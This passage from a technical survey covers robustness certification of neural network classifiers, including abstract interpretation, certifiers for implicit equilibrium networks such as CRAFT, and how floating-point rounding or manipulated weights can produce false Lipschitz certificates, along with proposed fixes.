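- **Branches.** The rules merge the results of both branches, so they need a bound on how merging affects the output distance. For distances that count elements, the two constants add up. For distances that measure how far the ends of an interval move, the larger constant is enough.
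- **Loops.** The result combines the outputs after 0, 1, 2, … passes. The rules require either a limit on the number of passes or a distance that behaves continuously as results accumulate. Without a limit, the constant is usually finite only if the loop body does not enlarge distances. For a loop that keeps dividing a number by 4, the rules give the exact constant of 1 for intervals.

The rules are sound but can overestimate k. For example, a program for ReLU sets x to 0 if x is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With signs as the property, each branch has constant 1, so the rules give 2, although the true constant is 1. With intervals, the rules fail on this program because the test "x < 0" has no finite constant. The sets {−3, 1} and {−3, −2, −1, 0, 1} span the same interval, but their negative values, {−3} and {−3, −2, −1}, span different ones. ReLU as a whole has constant 1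 for intervals if the distance between two intervals is the larger of the shifts in their endpoints, so a user can prove this separately and treat ReLU as a single step.

### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

Verifiers sometimes find counterexamples for which an expert would accept the network's answer. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show a handwritten 0 that the verifier α,β-CROWN altered until the network classified it as a 6, and the altered digit does look like a 6. They call a counterexample a false positive if the network's answer is among the labels that an expert would accept for the altered image.

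Asking an expert about thousands of images is impractical, so a vote among other networks determined which labels were acceptable. A label passed if at least 3 of 9 networks chose it for MNIST digits, or 4 of 13 for CIFAR-10 photographs. By this standard, 190 of 3320 counterexamples on MNIST (5.7%) and 75 of 2231 on CIFAR-10 (3.4%) were false positives.

They also checked the counterexamples for one MNIST network by hand, and then tried a weaker requirement that allows the network's answer to change, but only to a label that the vote accepts for the original image.

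| Requirement at radius 0.03 | Images proved robust | Counterexamples | False positives, judged by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 294 | 695 | 79 (11.4%) |
| Any label accepted by the vote | 307 | 682 | 22 (3.2%) |

The paper's text gives 12.86% for the first row, which does not match its counts. With either figure, the complaint is justified but explains only a small part of the network's failures. Nearly nine in ten counterexamples were real errors, and the weaker requirement added only 13 proofs.

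The weaker requirement can also miss errors. If the vote accepts both 1 and 7 for an ambiguous digit, the requirement allows the network to answer 1 even after a perturbation has made the digit clearly a 7. Afzal and colleagues counted false alarms but not missed errors of this kind.

A fixed closure operator addresses the expert's objection less well than the vote does, because the objection concerns particular ambiguous images. Merging 0 and 6 into one group would allow the confusion on every image, including a perfectly clear 0. Fixed groups better suit applications where some confusions are harmless whatever the image looks like.

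### Experiments with groups of classes

Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, tested such groups on trained models. They ran α,β-CROWN on 50 CIFAR-10 images under three alternative requirements: the prediction had to stay in the same class, the same one of four groups (such as mammals or land vehicles), or the same broad category (animals or vehicles).

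| ℓ∞ radius | Requirement | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | exact class | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/255 | four groups | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/255 | animal or vehicle | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | exact class | 27 | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | four groups | 36 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | animal or vehicle | 45 | 1 | 4 |

The number of robust images could not fall as the groups got coarser, because each requirement is weaker than the one before. The drop in timeouts is more informative, with the verifier reaching its 100-second limit at 2/255 on 12 images for the exact class but only 4 for the coarsest groups.

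In a second experiment, a simulated robot had to follow a person without colliding. Marzari and colleagues set strict limits on its speed and turning, and looser ones that were still tolerable. When the person walked toward the robot, a bright patch on the camera image or noise on all inputs made the robot break only the strict limits, while a partial sensor failure made it break both. A test with only the strict limits would have rated all three disturbances the same.

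The analyst chooses the groups, and a bad choice makes the proof worthless. Marzari and colleagues group stop signs with yield signs because both call for caution. A car that treats a stop sign as a yield sign may fail to stop, so this grouping is safe only if the car responds to both signs the same way. Marzari and colleagues suggest a fallback in which the car slows down and stops for either sign.

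These experiments test whether a prediction stays within a group but do not measure a constant k between input and output properties. Campion and colleagues report no experiments on trained models. Their closest example is the one-line ReLU program.

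## Certifying models whose output is a fixed point

An implicit network, also called a deep equilibrium network, has no fixed number of layers. Its hidden vector z is a solution of an equation

z = f(z, x), for example z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b),

and a final linear layer turns the solution into scores. In effect, the network applies one layer, with the same weights and the same input x, until the values stop changing. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, point out that training can differentiate the equation at its solution, which saves the memory that an ordinary deep network needs for its intermediate values. A certificate has to bound how far the solution moves when x changes.

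### How far the solution can move

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant κ < 1 in z and β in x. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one solution for every x. If z solves the equation for x and z′ solves it for x′, the triangle inequality gives

‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ‖f(z′, x′) − f(z, x′)‖ + ‖f(z, x′) − f(z, x)‖ ≤ κ‖z′ − z‖ + β‖x′ − x‖.

Collecting the terms in ‖z′ − z‖ yields

‖z′ − z‖ ≤ β/(1 − κ) · ‖x′ − x‖.

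The changed input enters again on every pass, so its effects add up to β(1 + κ + κ² + …) = β/(1 − κ). With κ = 0.9 and β = 1 this factor is 10, and f(z, x) = 0.9z + x attains it because its fixed point is z = 10x. If the final layer is non-expansive in ℓ2, a margin of 3 certifies a radius of 3/(10√2) ≈ 0.21, a tenth of the radius certified for the small network with the same margin.

### Why non-expansiveness is not enough

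At κ = 1 the bound becomes infinite, and the solution can jump. For example, the function f(z, x) = min(1, z + x), with z and x between 0 and 1, is non-expansive in each argument. At x = 0 every z is a solution, and the least one is 0. When x > 0, the only solution is 1, because f(z, x) > z for every z < 1. An input change of 0.001 therefore moves the least solution from 0 to 1, and an iteration that starts at 0 takes 1000 passes to reach it. Replacing z + x with κz + x, where κ < 1, makes the solution min(1, x/(1 − κ)), which rises more steeply with x as κ approaches 1.

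The spectral norm of W alone does not determine whether z = ReLU(Wz + x) has exactly one solution. The small network's matrices, W1 and W2, both have spectral norm 1. W2 is a reflection that leaves (2, 1) unchanged, so if W = W2, every non-negative multiple of (2, 1) is a solution when x = 0, and no solution exists when x = (0.2, 0.1). If W is the rotation W1, the equation has exactly one solution for every input x.

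### Conditions for a single, stable solution

Winston and Kolter's monotone operator equilibrium network, or monDEQ, requires a number m > 0 such that

vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖₂² for every vector v.

For W1 the left side equals 0.4‖v‖₂², so m = 0.4. For W2 the left side is zero at v = (2, 1), so no positive m exists. "Monotone" is used here in the operator theory sense, whereas in the two previous sections it meant that f preserves order.

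For ReLU, the condition leads quickly to a sensitivity bound. Let d be the change in the solution and a = Wd + Uδ the change just before the ReLU. The inequality behind LipSDP, d_i(a_i − d_i) ≥ 0, sums to ‖d‖₂² ≤ dᵀa. Hence dᵀ(I − W)d ≤ dᵀUδ, and so

‖d‖₂ ≤ ‖U‖/m · ‖δ‖₂.

With δ = 0 this also proves that there cannot be two solutions. For W1 and U = I, the factor is 2.5.

To satisfy the condition throughout training, Winston and Kolter compute W from two unconstrained matrices P and Q:

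W = (1 − m)I − PᵀP + Q − Qᵀ.

The terms Q and Qᵀ cancel in vᵀWv, so vᵀ(I − W)v = m‖v‖₂² + ‖Pv‖₂². *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies monDEQs stored at reduced precision. If rounding turns W into W + E, the condition still holds with m − ‖E‖ in place of m, so the model still has exactly one solution if the spectral norm ‖E‖ is less than m.

A unique solution does not mean that repeating the layer finds it. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, give an example with b = 0 and

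W = [[−4, −1], [1, −4]], U = [[1, 1], [−1, 1]],

which predicts class 1 if the score z1 − z2 is positive. At x = (0.2, 0.5), plain iteration from zero alternates forever between (0, 0) and (0.7, 0.3). A damped step,

z ← ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)),

has the same solution and converges if α is small enough. With α = 0.1 it gives (0.07, 0.03), then (0.102, 0.052), and approaches (0.123, 0.085), where the score is 0.038. Peaceman–Rachford splitting, another solver, converges for every positive α and usually in fewer steps, but it has to invert a matrix that contains W.

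Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, developed the corresponding theory for ℓ∞. Their condition is μ∞(W) < 1, where

μ∞(W) = max over i of (w_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |w_ij|).

This is the largest absolute row sum, except that the diagonal entry keeps its sign, so a strongly negative diagonal helps. In the two-value example, μ∞(W) is −3 although the ℓ∞ norm of W is 5. To see why the sign matters, let component i of the solution change the most, by an amount D. ReLU passes on at most the change it receives, with the same sign, so D ≤ μ∞(W) · D + ‖U‖∞ · ‖δ‖∞, and

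D ≤ ‖U‖∞ / (1 − μ∞(W)) · ‖δ‖∞.

Jafarpour and colleagues state the bound with 0 in place of a negative μ∞(W), which makes it looser. They also allow each component its own scale. W1 still fails their condition, because its rows give 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and no rescaling brings both below 1. A network can therefore have a guarantee in one norm but not in the other.

On MNIST, their networks classified 97.7% of test images correctly, against 97.6% for monDEQs and 97.2% for implicit networks under the stricter condition that the ℓ∞ norm of W is below 1. Penalizing the sensitivity bound during training lowered it by two orders of magnitude.

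### Mixed-monotone interval bounds

*Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues, 2021) bounds the solution around a particular input by computing an interval for each hidden value. The method builds an embedded network with twice as many hidden values, since each original one needs a lower end l and an upper end u.

In the example, let every input vary by up to 0.05 around (0.2, 0.5). Then x1 + x2 lies in [0.6, 0.8] and x2 − x1 in [0.2, 0.4], and the embedded network solves

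l1 = ReLU(−4l1 − u2 + 0.6), u1 = ReLU(−4u1 − l2 + 0.8),

l2 = ReLU(−4l2 + l1 + 0.2), u2 = ReLU(−4u2 + u1 + 0.4).

For a negative weight on another neuron, the embedded network uses the opposite end of that neuron's interval, as in ordinary interval arithmetic. But the weight −4 multiplies the neuron's own value, which must be the same on both sides of the equation, so the network uses the same end of the interval on both sides. Its solution is [0.098, 0.148] for z1 and [0.060, 0.110] for z2.

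The intervals are sound because an averaged iteration preserves the order l ≤ z ≤ u. Each step moves every value a fraction α of the way toward the right-hand side of its equation. Raising a neuron's own value by t raises the result of the step by at least (1 − α − 4α)t, which is nonnegative for α up to 0.2. For every other neuron, the step uses whichever end of its interval makes the bound valid. So if the three sequences start in this order, they stay in it. They all converge because μ∞(W) < 1, and their limits are therefore in the same order.

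Ordinary interval arithmetic would pair l1 with −4u1 and u1 with −4l1. One solution of the resulting equations gives the intervals [0, 0.8] and [0, 1.2], which are useless. Another has lower bounds above its upper bounds, so the condition on μ∞(W) no longer ensures a unique solution.

| Method | Lower bound on the score at ℓ∞ radius 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary interval equations | −1.2 |
| ℓ∞ sensitivity bound | −0.012 |
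| Mixed-monotone intervals | −0.012 |
| ℓ2 sensitivity bound | 0.010 |
| True minimum | 0.015 |

The ℓ2 bound does well here because there are only two inputs. For an image, converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 loosens the bound far more, and the ℓ2 bound usually does worse.

Evaluating the embedded network takes about as much computation as two forward passes. For classifiers, Jafarpour and colleagues bound the differences between scores directly, the same technique as folding the class difference into the last layer. On an MNIST network that satisfied their condition, the method certified clearly more than either a Lipschitz bound or ordinary interval propagation. For a feedforward network written in implicit form, the method reduces to the interval rule of Gowal and colleagues.

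### CRAFT: describing only the solutions

Mixed-monotone intervals fail in the example because they treat z1 and z2 as independent. Zonotopes preserve the dependence between them, but they need a way to handle the loop. The standard loop analysis merges the descriptions of all passes, since a program might stop after any of them. Müller and colleagues ran this analysis on the example with zonotopes, and the resulting score interval contained 0.

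Their verifier, CRAFT, describes only the solutions. It applies an abstract version of the solver step to a set S_n of hidden values, for all permitted inputs together, and obtains S_(n+1), which it does not merge with earlier sets. If S_n contains S_(n+1), then S_(n+1) contains the solution for every permitted input. This is because the real solver, started anywhere in S_n, stays in S_(n+1) from its first step on. For each input, it converges to the same solution from any starting point, and since S_(n+1) is closed, that solution lies in S_(n+1).

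CRAFT can then keep applying abstract solver steps. A solver step maps each solution to itself, so applying a sound abstract step to a set that contains all solutions gives another set that contains them, even if the new set does not lie inside the old one. In the two-value example, the extra steps tighten the set enough to prove class 1. On a monDEQ with 87 hidden values, CRAFT proved robustness for 30 of 100 MNIST images at ℓ∞ radius 0.05. It proved none when Müller and colleagues required the final set to lie inside its predecessor.

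The containment check is the expensive part. Every pass through a ReLU adds noise terms to a zonotope, and deciding exactly whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete. CRAFT therefore uses CH-Zonotopes, sets of the form

a + Aν + diag(b)η, with all entries of ν and η between −1 and 1,

where a is the center and b adds an upright box. Before each check, CRAFT replaces the accumulated columns of A with a square, invertible matrix. It writes every old column as a combination of new directions, adds up the absolute coefficients for each direction, and stretches that direction by the total. The new set is larger but contains the old one.

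When A is invertible, containment can be checked by direct calculation. If the sets have no boxes and share a center, a point A′ν′ of the inner set equals Aν for ν = A⁻¹A′ν′. The entries of ν stay between −1 and 1 if the absolute values in every row of A⁻¹A′ sum to at most 1. For example, if A has columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), the outer set is a diamond. For an upright square of half-width 0.8, the row sums are 0.8, so the diamond contains the square. The full check adds a term for whatever part of the center shift and the inner box the outer box does not cover. Its running time grows as the cube of the number of hidden values, while that of an earlier approximate check grew as roughly the sixth power.

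CRAFT deliberately enlarges its sets when searching for containment, because a loose set shrinks more readily than a tight one. Without this enlargement, it found containment for only 50 of the 100 images and proved robustness for 9.

The table compares CRAFT with a semidefinite method on the 87-value network, using results from the 2023 version of the paper. The counts are out of 100 images, and the times are averages per correctly classified image.

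| ℓ∞ radius | Withstood attack | Semidefinite: proved | Semidefinite: seconds | CRAFT: proved | CRAFT: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 1388 | 99 | 1.4 |
| 0.02 | 98 | 92 | 1187 | 98 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 600 | 30 | 15.8 |
| 0.07 | 42 | 5 | 388 | 5 | 14.5 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 0 | 214 | 0 | 9.8 |

CRAFT's main advantage is speed. At the larger radii, both methods fail to certify most of the images that withstand attack. The semidefinite method could not handle more than 87 hidden values, whereas CRAFT also ran on a convolutional monDEQ with 800. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, that network classified 55 of 100 images correctly, 32 withstood an attack, and CRAFT certified 29. Since CRAFT left only three images undecided, the low certified accuracy was mainly due to the network. Feedforward networks trained with interval bounds have reached more than twice this certified accuracy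 at the same radius.

CRAFT is not guaranteed to find containment, even when the real solver converges quickly. It also certifies the exact solution of the equation, while a program returns an approximation because it stops once its steps are small. For a contraction with κ = 0.9, a last step of length 0.001 can leave the program's output 0.009 away from the solution.

### Equations with several solutions

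All these methods rely on a unique solution, which general equilibrium networks don't have. Borisevich (2026), in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, instead starts from an input with a known solution and follows that solution as the input gradually changes. Numerical checks ensure that the method stays on the same branch of solutions, and it can pass simple folds, where a branch turns back. It returns either a certified result or "inconclusive". A certified result establishes which solution the network uses at one input, but a robustness certificate would have to cover a whole ball of inputs.

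Another option is to bound all solutions together. Rasheed and Garg (2026), in *Bounding Fixed Points of Non-Monotone Processes*, do this for functions that need not preserve order. They enclose f between two monotone functions:

f^u(x) = sup of f(y) over y ≤ x, f^ℓ(x) = inf of f(y) over y ≥ x.

If p is a fixed point of f, then p = f(p) ≤ f^u(p), so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem p is at most the greatest fixed point of f^u. By the same argument, p is at least the least fixed point of f^ℓ.

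Their example is f(x1, x2) = (1 − x2², x1/2) on the unit square. The envelopes confine all fixed points to the box from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5). Recomputing them within this box raises the lower corner to (0.75, 0.375), and another round lowers the upper corner to about (0.859, 0.430). Further rounds shrink the box toward the only fixed point, near (0.828, 0.414). As in the embedded network, the lower bound on x2 determines the upper bound on x1.

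Rasheed and Garg apply the method to logic programs and program analysis, where the envelopes often have simple formulas, but do not test it on neural networks. The method also cannot remove a real ambiguity. For min(1, z + x) at x = 0, both envelopes equal the function itself, and the bounds are 0 and 1.

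## Checking that a certificate holds on the deployed model

A certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but the deployed model is a program that rounds almost every result. Anyone deciding whether to accept a certificate therefore needs to compare the theorem with the program. The first thing to check is the Lipschitz constant, because every certificate for the model depends on it. The second is the scale of ε, which takes minutes to check and can change the radius by a factor of five. The hardest thing to check is whether the proof covers the arithmetic the model runs.

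### Whether the constant is a true upper bound

GloRo's reference implementation estimates spectral norms with power iteration, which approaches them from below and so can underestimate them. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three more flaws in the implementation, each of which can cause it to certify inputs that are not robust.

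The most damaging error is in the rescaling. The program rescales its vector to length 1 by dividing it by its length plus 10⁻⁹. The added 10⁻⁹ prevents division by zero and is harmless unless the length is itself tiny. For a layer with the single weight 10⁻⁵, one round shrinks a vector of length 1 to 10⁻¹⁰, and the rescaled vector then has length 0.09 instead of 1. The program computes a norm of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶ for this layer, which is almost 6% too low.

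A dishonest publisher can exploit this without changing what a model computes. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. ReLU preserves the factor of ½, so the doubling cancels it and the scores stay the same. The product of the layers' norms also stays the same, but once the halved weights were small enough, GloRo's program computed tiny constants. It reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and certified at ℓ2 radius 1.58, more than five times the radius in the paper's other MNIST tests. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

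Another bug affects ties. To compute the "not certified" output, the program should compare the predicted class with every other class, but it skips every class whose score equals the top score. If all the scores are equal, it has nothing to compare and certifies the input at every radius. In the small network this would happen at (0.5, −0.5), which lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs by gradient descent, and this search found them for models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

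Rounding causes the remaining flaw. If the weights are close to 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest size that 32-bit numbers can represent accurately, the computed constants round to 0 and the program again certifies everything.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks code against a written specification. The specification requires that whenever the certifier accepts a score vector, every input with those scores is robust at radius ε. The program calculates with exact fractions and uses Gram iteration to find an upper bound on each norm. To keep the fractions short, it truncates every matrix entry to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with a method that approaches them from above. The proof assumes a few textbook facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz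 inequality.

Making the certificates sound reduced accuracy very little. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, certified robust accuracy at radius 0.3 was 95.40%, 0.01 percentage points below GloRo's figure for the same network. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, it was 35.95%, 0.22 points below. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, after which each prediction took about 8 milliseconds. GloRo's estimates are therefore good enough for training, and they are nearly right for models built in good faith. But a reviewer cannot tell from the reported accuracy whether a model was built in good faith, so a constant that comes only from power iteration is a reason to reject or recompute the certificate.

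Networks built from non-expansive layers need the same check, because computers round the weights when storing them. In float32, the usual 32-bit format, 0.6 becomes about 0.600000024 and 0.8 becomes about 0.800000012. Both matrices of the small network then have spectral norm 1.000000024, so strictly speaking the stored network is no longer non-expansive.

Such errors are usually small. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, ran random inputs through their layers in 32-bit arithmetic, and the ratio of output length to input length stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001. But random inputs may miss the direction that a layer stretches most. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) multiplied the measured norms of all the layers and found products within 0.000025 of 1. Correcting for this lowered some certified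 accuracies by 0.01 points. Even the corrected accuracies are not based on a proved upper bound, because the norms were estimated with 50 rounds of power iteration. Gram iteration on the finished weights would give a proved bound.

### Whether ε refers to raw or scaled inputs

Many image pipelines subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before the network receives the image. Subtracting the mean leaves distances between images unchanged, but dividing by 0.25 multiplies them by 4, so a network that is non-expansive in its scaled inputs has Lipschitz constant 4 in the original pixels. For the small network, dividing the raw input (0.5, 0.25) by 0.25 gives (2, 1), where the certified radius is 2.12. In raw units, that radius is 0.53.

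Color channels often have different divisors, and multiplying a certified radius in scaled inputs by the smallest divisor gives a safe radius in pixels. For CIFAR-10 the usual divisors are 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010, so scaling can enlarge a perturbation by a factor of 1/0.1994, or about 5. A certificate for radius 36/255 in scaled inputs therefore guarantees only about 7/255 in pixels.

The cleanest solution is to include the scaling in the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add noise to the original image and standardize the result in the network's first layer, so their radii are in pixel units. Trockman and Kolter also keep inputs between 0 and 1 and treat normalization as a layer. They got their best certified results without normalization, which leaves the constant at 1. To check someone else's certificate, a reviewer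 can find the point in the code where the perturbation is supposed to enter. The constant has to cover every operation after that point, including resizing.

### Why a network that rounds is not a Lipschitz function

Even with a valid constant in the right units, the proof may describe a different function from the one that runs. For example, f(x) = (1 + x) − 1 returns x in real arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Float32 numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so just above 1 they are 2⁻²³ apart. In float32, x = 2⁻²⁴ gives 0, because 1 + 2⁻²⁴ is halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds down to 1. The next larger x is only 2⁻⁴⁷ away, but its sum rounds up and gives 2⁻²³, so the output moves about 17 million times as far as the input.

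If x could be any real number, the output would jump by 2⁻²³ between arbitrarily close inputs, so no Lipschitz constant would exist. A program can receive only finitely many inputs, so the ratio of output change to input change has a maximum, but a Lipschitz constant in the millions is too large to give a useful certificate.

### Searching for false certificates

Lipschitz certificates usually understate the true radius, and the difference might be large enough to cover the rounding error. Murray (2026) tested this idea in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using the Dafny certifier, which computes in exact arithmetic and treats the network as if it did too.

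One search looked for any false certificate, however small its radius. Starting from a test image, it used an attack to cross the decision boundary, then bisected back until it had two inputs on opposite sides, so close together that the certifier still certified one of them as robust at that distance. The search stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each of the three naturally trained models, which classify MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. When the same models ran in float16, a 16-bit format, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009. False certificates still existed in float64, a 64-bit format, but their radii were below 10⁻¹⁴.

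A second search used the models' standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. It started from every certified test image, considered only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, and found no false certificate. Rounding errors in these models are tiny, and most images pass the check by a wide margin. However, the search does not prove that every certificate is valid, and the certifier does not account for the size of the rounding errors.

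An attacker who controls the weights can make those errors large. Murray added a bias of 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model, and gave the output layer a bias that cancels it. In real arithmetic the scores hardly change, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same because it does not depend on biases. In float32, however, numbers near 10⁶ are 0.0625 apart. In the small network, this bias turns the hidden values 0.4 and 2.2 at (2, 1) into 1,000,000.375 and 1,000,002.1875, and subtracting the bias later does not restore the lost digits.

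The table gives the number of ordinary test images that the certifier accepted at the standard radius even though the model assigns a different class to another image within that radius.

| Model | Bias added to each hidden value | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

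The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher. The problem is hard to detect from accuracy, because the altered MNIST model still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The Dafny proof covers only networks without biases, but extending it to biases in real arithmetic would not have prevented these errors.

A reviewer therefore needs to know where the weights came from. If a trusted team trained a float32 model in the usual way, a certificate that assumes real arithmetic is probably right at a standard radius, though it is unproved for the running program. If the weights come from an unknown source, such a certificate is not enough.

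### Adding an allowance for rounding

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and accounts for rounding separately. Let M_j be the lead of the predicted class y over class j, as the program computes it at x. The new test is

M_j − L_yj · ε − E(0) − E(ε) > 0 for every class j other than y,

where E(ρ) is a bound on how much rounding can change this lead at any input within distance ρ of x. To see why the test works, start from M_j. The exact lead at x may be smaller by E(0). Moving to a perturbed input x′ reduces the exact lead by at most L_yj · ε. The lead that the program computes at x′ may then be smaller by another E(ε), and the test requires that it still be positive.

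Finding E(ε) takes two quantities per layer that hold for the whole ball. The number r_i bounds the length of the exact output of layer i, and D_i bounds how far the computed output can be from it. They start at r_0 = ‖x‖₂ + ε and D_0 = 0, since the program uses its input exactly as received. For ReLU layers,

r_i = ‖W_i‖ · r_(i−1) + ‖b_i‖₂,

D_i = (‖W_i‖ + κ · ‖|W_i|‖) · D_(i−1) + κ · ‖|W_i|‖ · r_(i−1) + u · ‖b_i‖₂,

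plus a negligible term for numbers close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in float32, and κ = (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1 is roughly (n + 1)u for a layer with n inputs. The matrix |W_i| contains the absolute values of the weights, because rounding errors need not cancel when the products themselves do. The first term of D_i carries earlier errors forward, and the others add the layer's own. A similar formula for the difference between two output scores then gives E(ε), and repeating the calculation with ε = 0 gives E(0).

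At (2, 1) with ε = 1, the small network's total allowance is about 0.000004, which hardly matters next to a margin of 3. With the bias of 10⁶, the allowance rises to 1.43 and the certified radius drops from 2.12 to about 1.1.

These error bounds fail if a number overflows, which in float32 happens above about 3.4 × 10³⁸. So before computing D_i, the method uses r_(i−1) and D_(i−1) to check that no product or sum in layer i can get that large anywhere in the ball. Both numbers are known at the input, so the checks and bounds can alternate from layer to layer without circular reasoning.

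All of this requires upper bounds on the norms of W_i and |W_i|. Murray replaces the slow exact fractions with Gram iteration in float64, bounds the rounding error of every matrix product, and adds that bound before taking the square roots. The iteration can use WWᵀ instead of WᵀW when WWᵀ is smaller. For the CIFAR-10 network, the calculation takes 19.5 seconds and agrees with the exact result to about ten digits.

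If there is time before deployment, measurements can shrink the allowance. The reviewer also runs the model in float64 and measures the distance between the two versions' last hidden vectors. This distance, plus the much smaller error bound for float64, replaces the worst-case deviation at x. The float64 run also gives the hidden vectors' actual norms, which yield smaller values of r_i for the ball.

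### What the allowance costs

The new test rejected every false certificate from both searches. On the models with malicious biases, it certified no images at the standard radii, so it also rejected thousands for which the attack had found no counterexample.

The next table shows certified robust accuracy, in percent, for ordinary float32 models. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, in 62 classes for ByClass and 47 for Balanced. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset with 28 measurements per event and two classes. The last column gives the time per input on a laptop processor, without and with the float64 measurements.

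| Model | ε | Real arithmetic | With allowance | With measurements | Norms, computed once | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 5.5 s | 2.0–5.3 ms |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 10.3 s | 3.8–9.0 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 19.5 s | 5.7–14.3 ms |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | 192.4 s | 4.1–13.9 ms |
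| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 18.4 s | 3.5–8.0 ms |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 90.8 s | 7.7–16.4 ms |

For HIGGS, ε is measured on standardized inputs, so a radius of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation if only one measurement changes. Readers who want physical units must convert each measurement separately.

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset with a large loss of certified images. The share of images certified, whether or not the prediction is right, falls from 46.1% to 18.9%, and measurements raise it to 33.0%. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the perturbation term L_yj · ε grows with ε. The initial bound r_0 is 207 times ε on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times on EMNIST-ByClass, so the average rounding allowance on CIFAR-10 is slightly larger than the average perturbation term. Network size does not explain the loss, because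 EMNIST-ByClass uses the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 percentage points.

Widening the layers also reduces the share of certified inputs, but by less. As the hidden layers of the HIGGS network grew from 128 to 1024 neurons, the loss in certified inputs rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points. Using measurements limited the loss to 1.4 points or less.

### Comparison with ERAN

Most verifiers ignore rounding in the network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou among those that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, accounts for rounding. Its GPUPoly component computes DeepPoly's linear bounds on a graphics processor.

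GPUPoly certifies ℓ∞ boxes, so Murray divided each ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of inputs. The resulting box lies inside the ℓ2 ball, so it is easier to certify than the ball itself. In float64, neither tool lost any certificates to rounding. In float32, GPUPoly as shipped also runs its own analysis in 32 bits, which widens its bounds so much that it certifies almost nothing on four of five models. Murray therefore built a more permissive version that runs the analysis in 64 bits and accounts for the network's float32 rounding only in products. This version is not fully sound, but it gives an upper estimate of what GPUPoly could certify.

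| Model | Murray's certifier, float32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32, generous | GPUPoly, float32, as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The figures are again certified robust accuracy in percent. The contrast is clearest on CIFAR-10, where linear bounds do better in real arithmetic but far worse once rounding is counted. GPUPoly widens every product in its backward pass to allow for rounding, and these allowances compound with the network's depth and width. Murray's method adds a single allowance to the margin. It was also at least 11 times as fast as GPUPoly, which took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image even on a data-center graphics processor.

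The choice of models favors Murray's side, because GloRo training, which keeps the global Lipschitz constant small, produced all five networks.

### What the computer has checked

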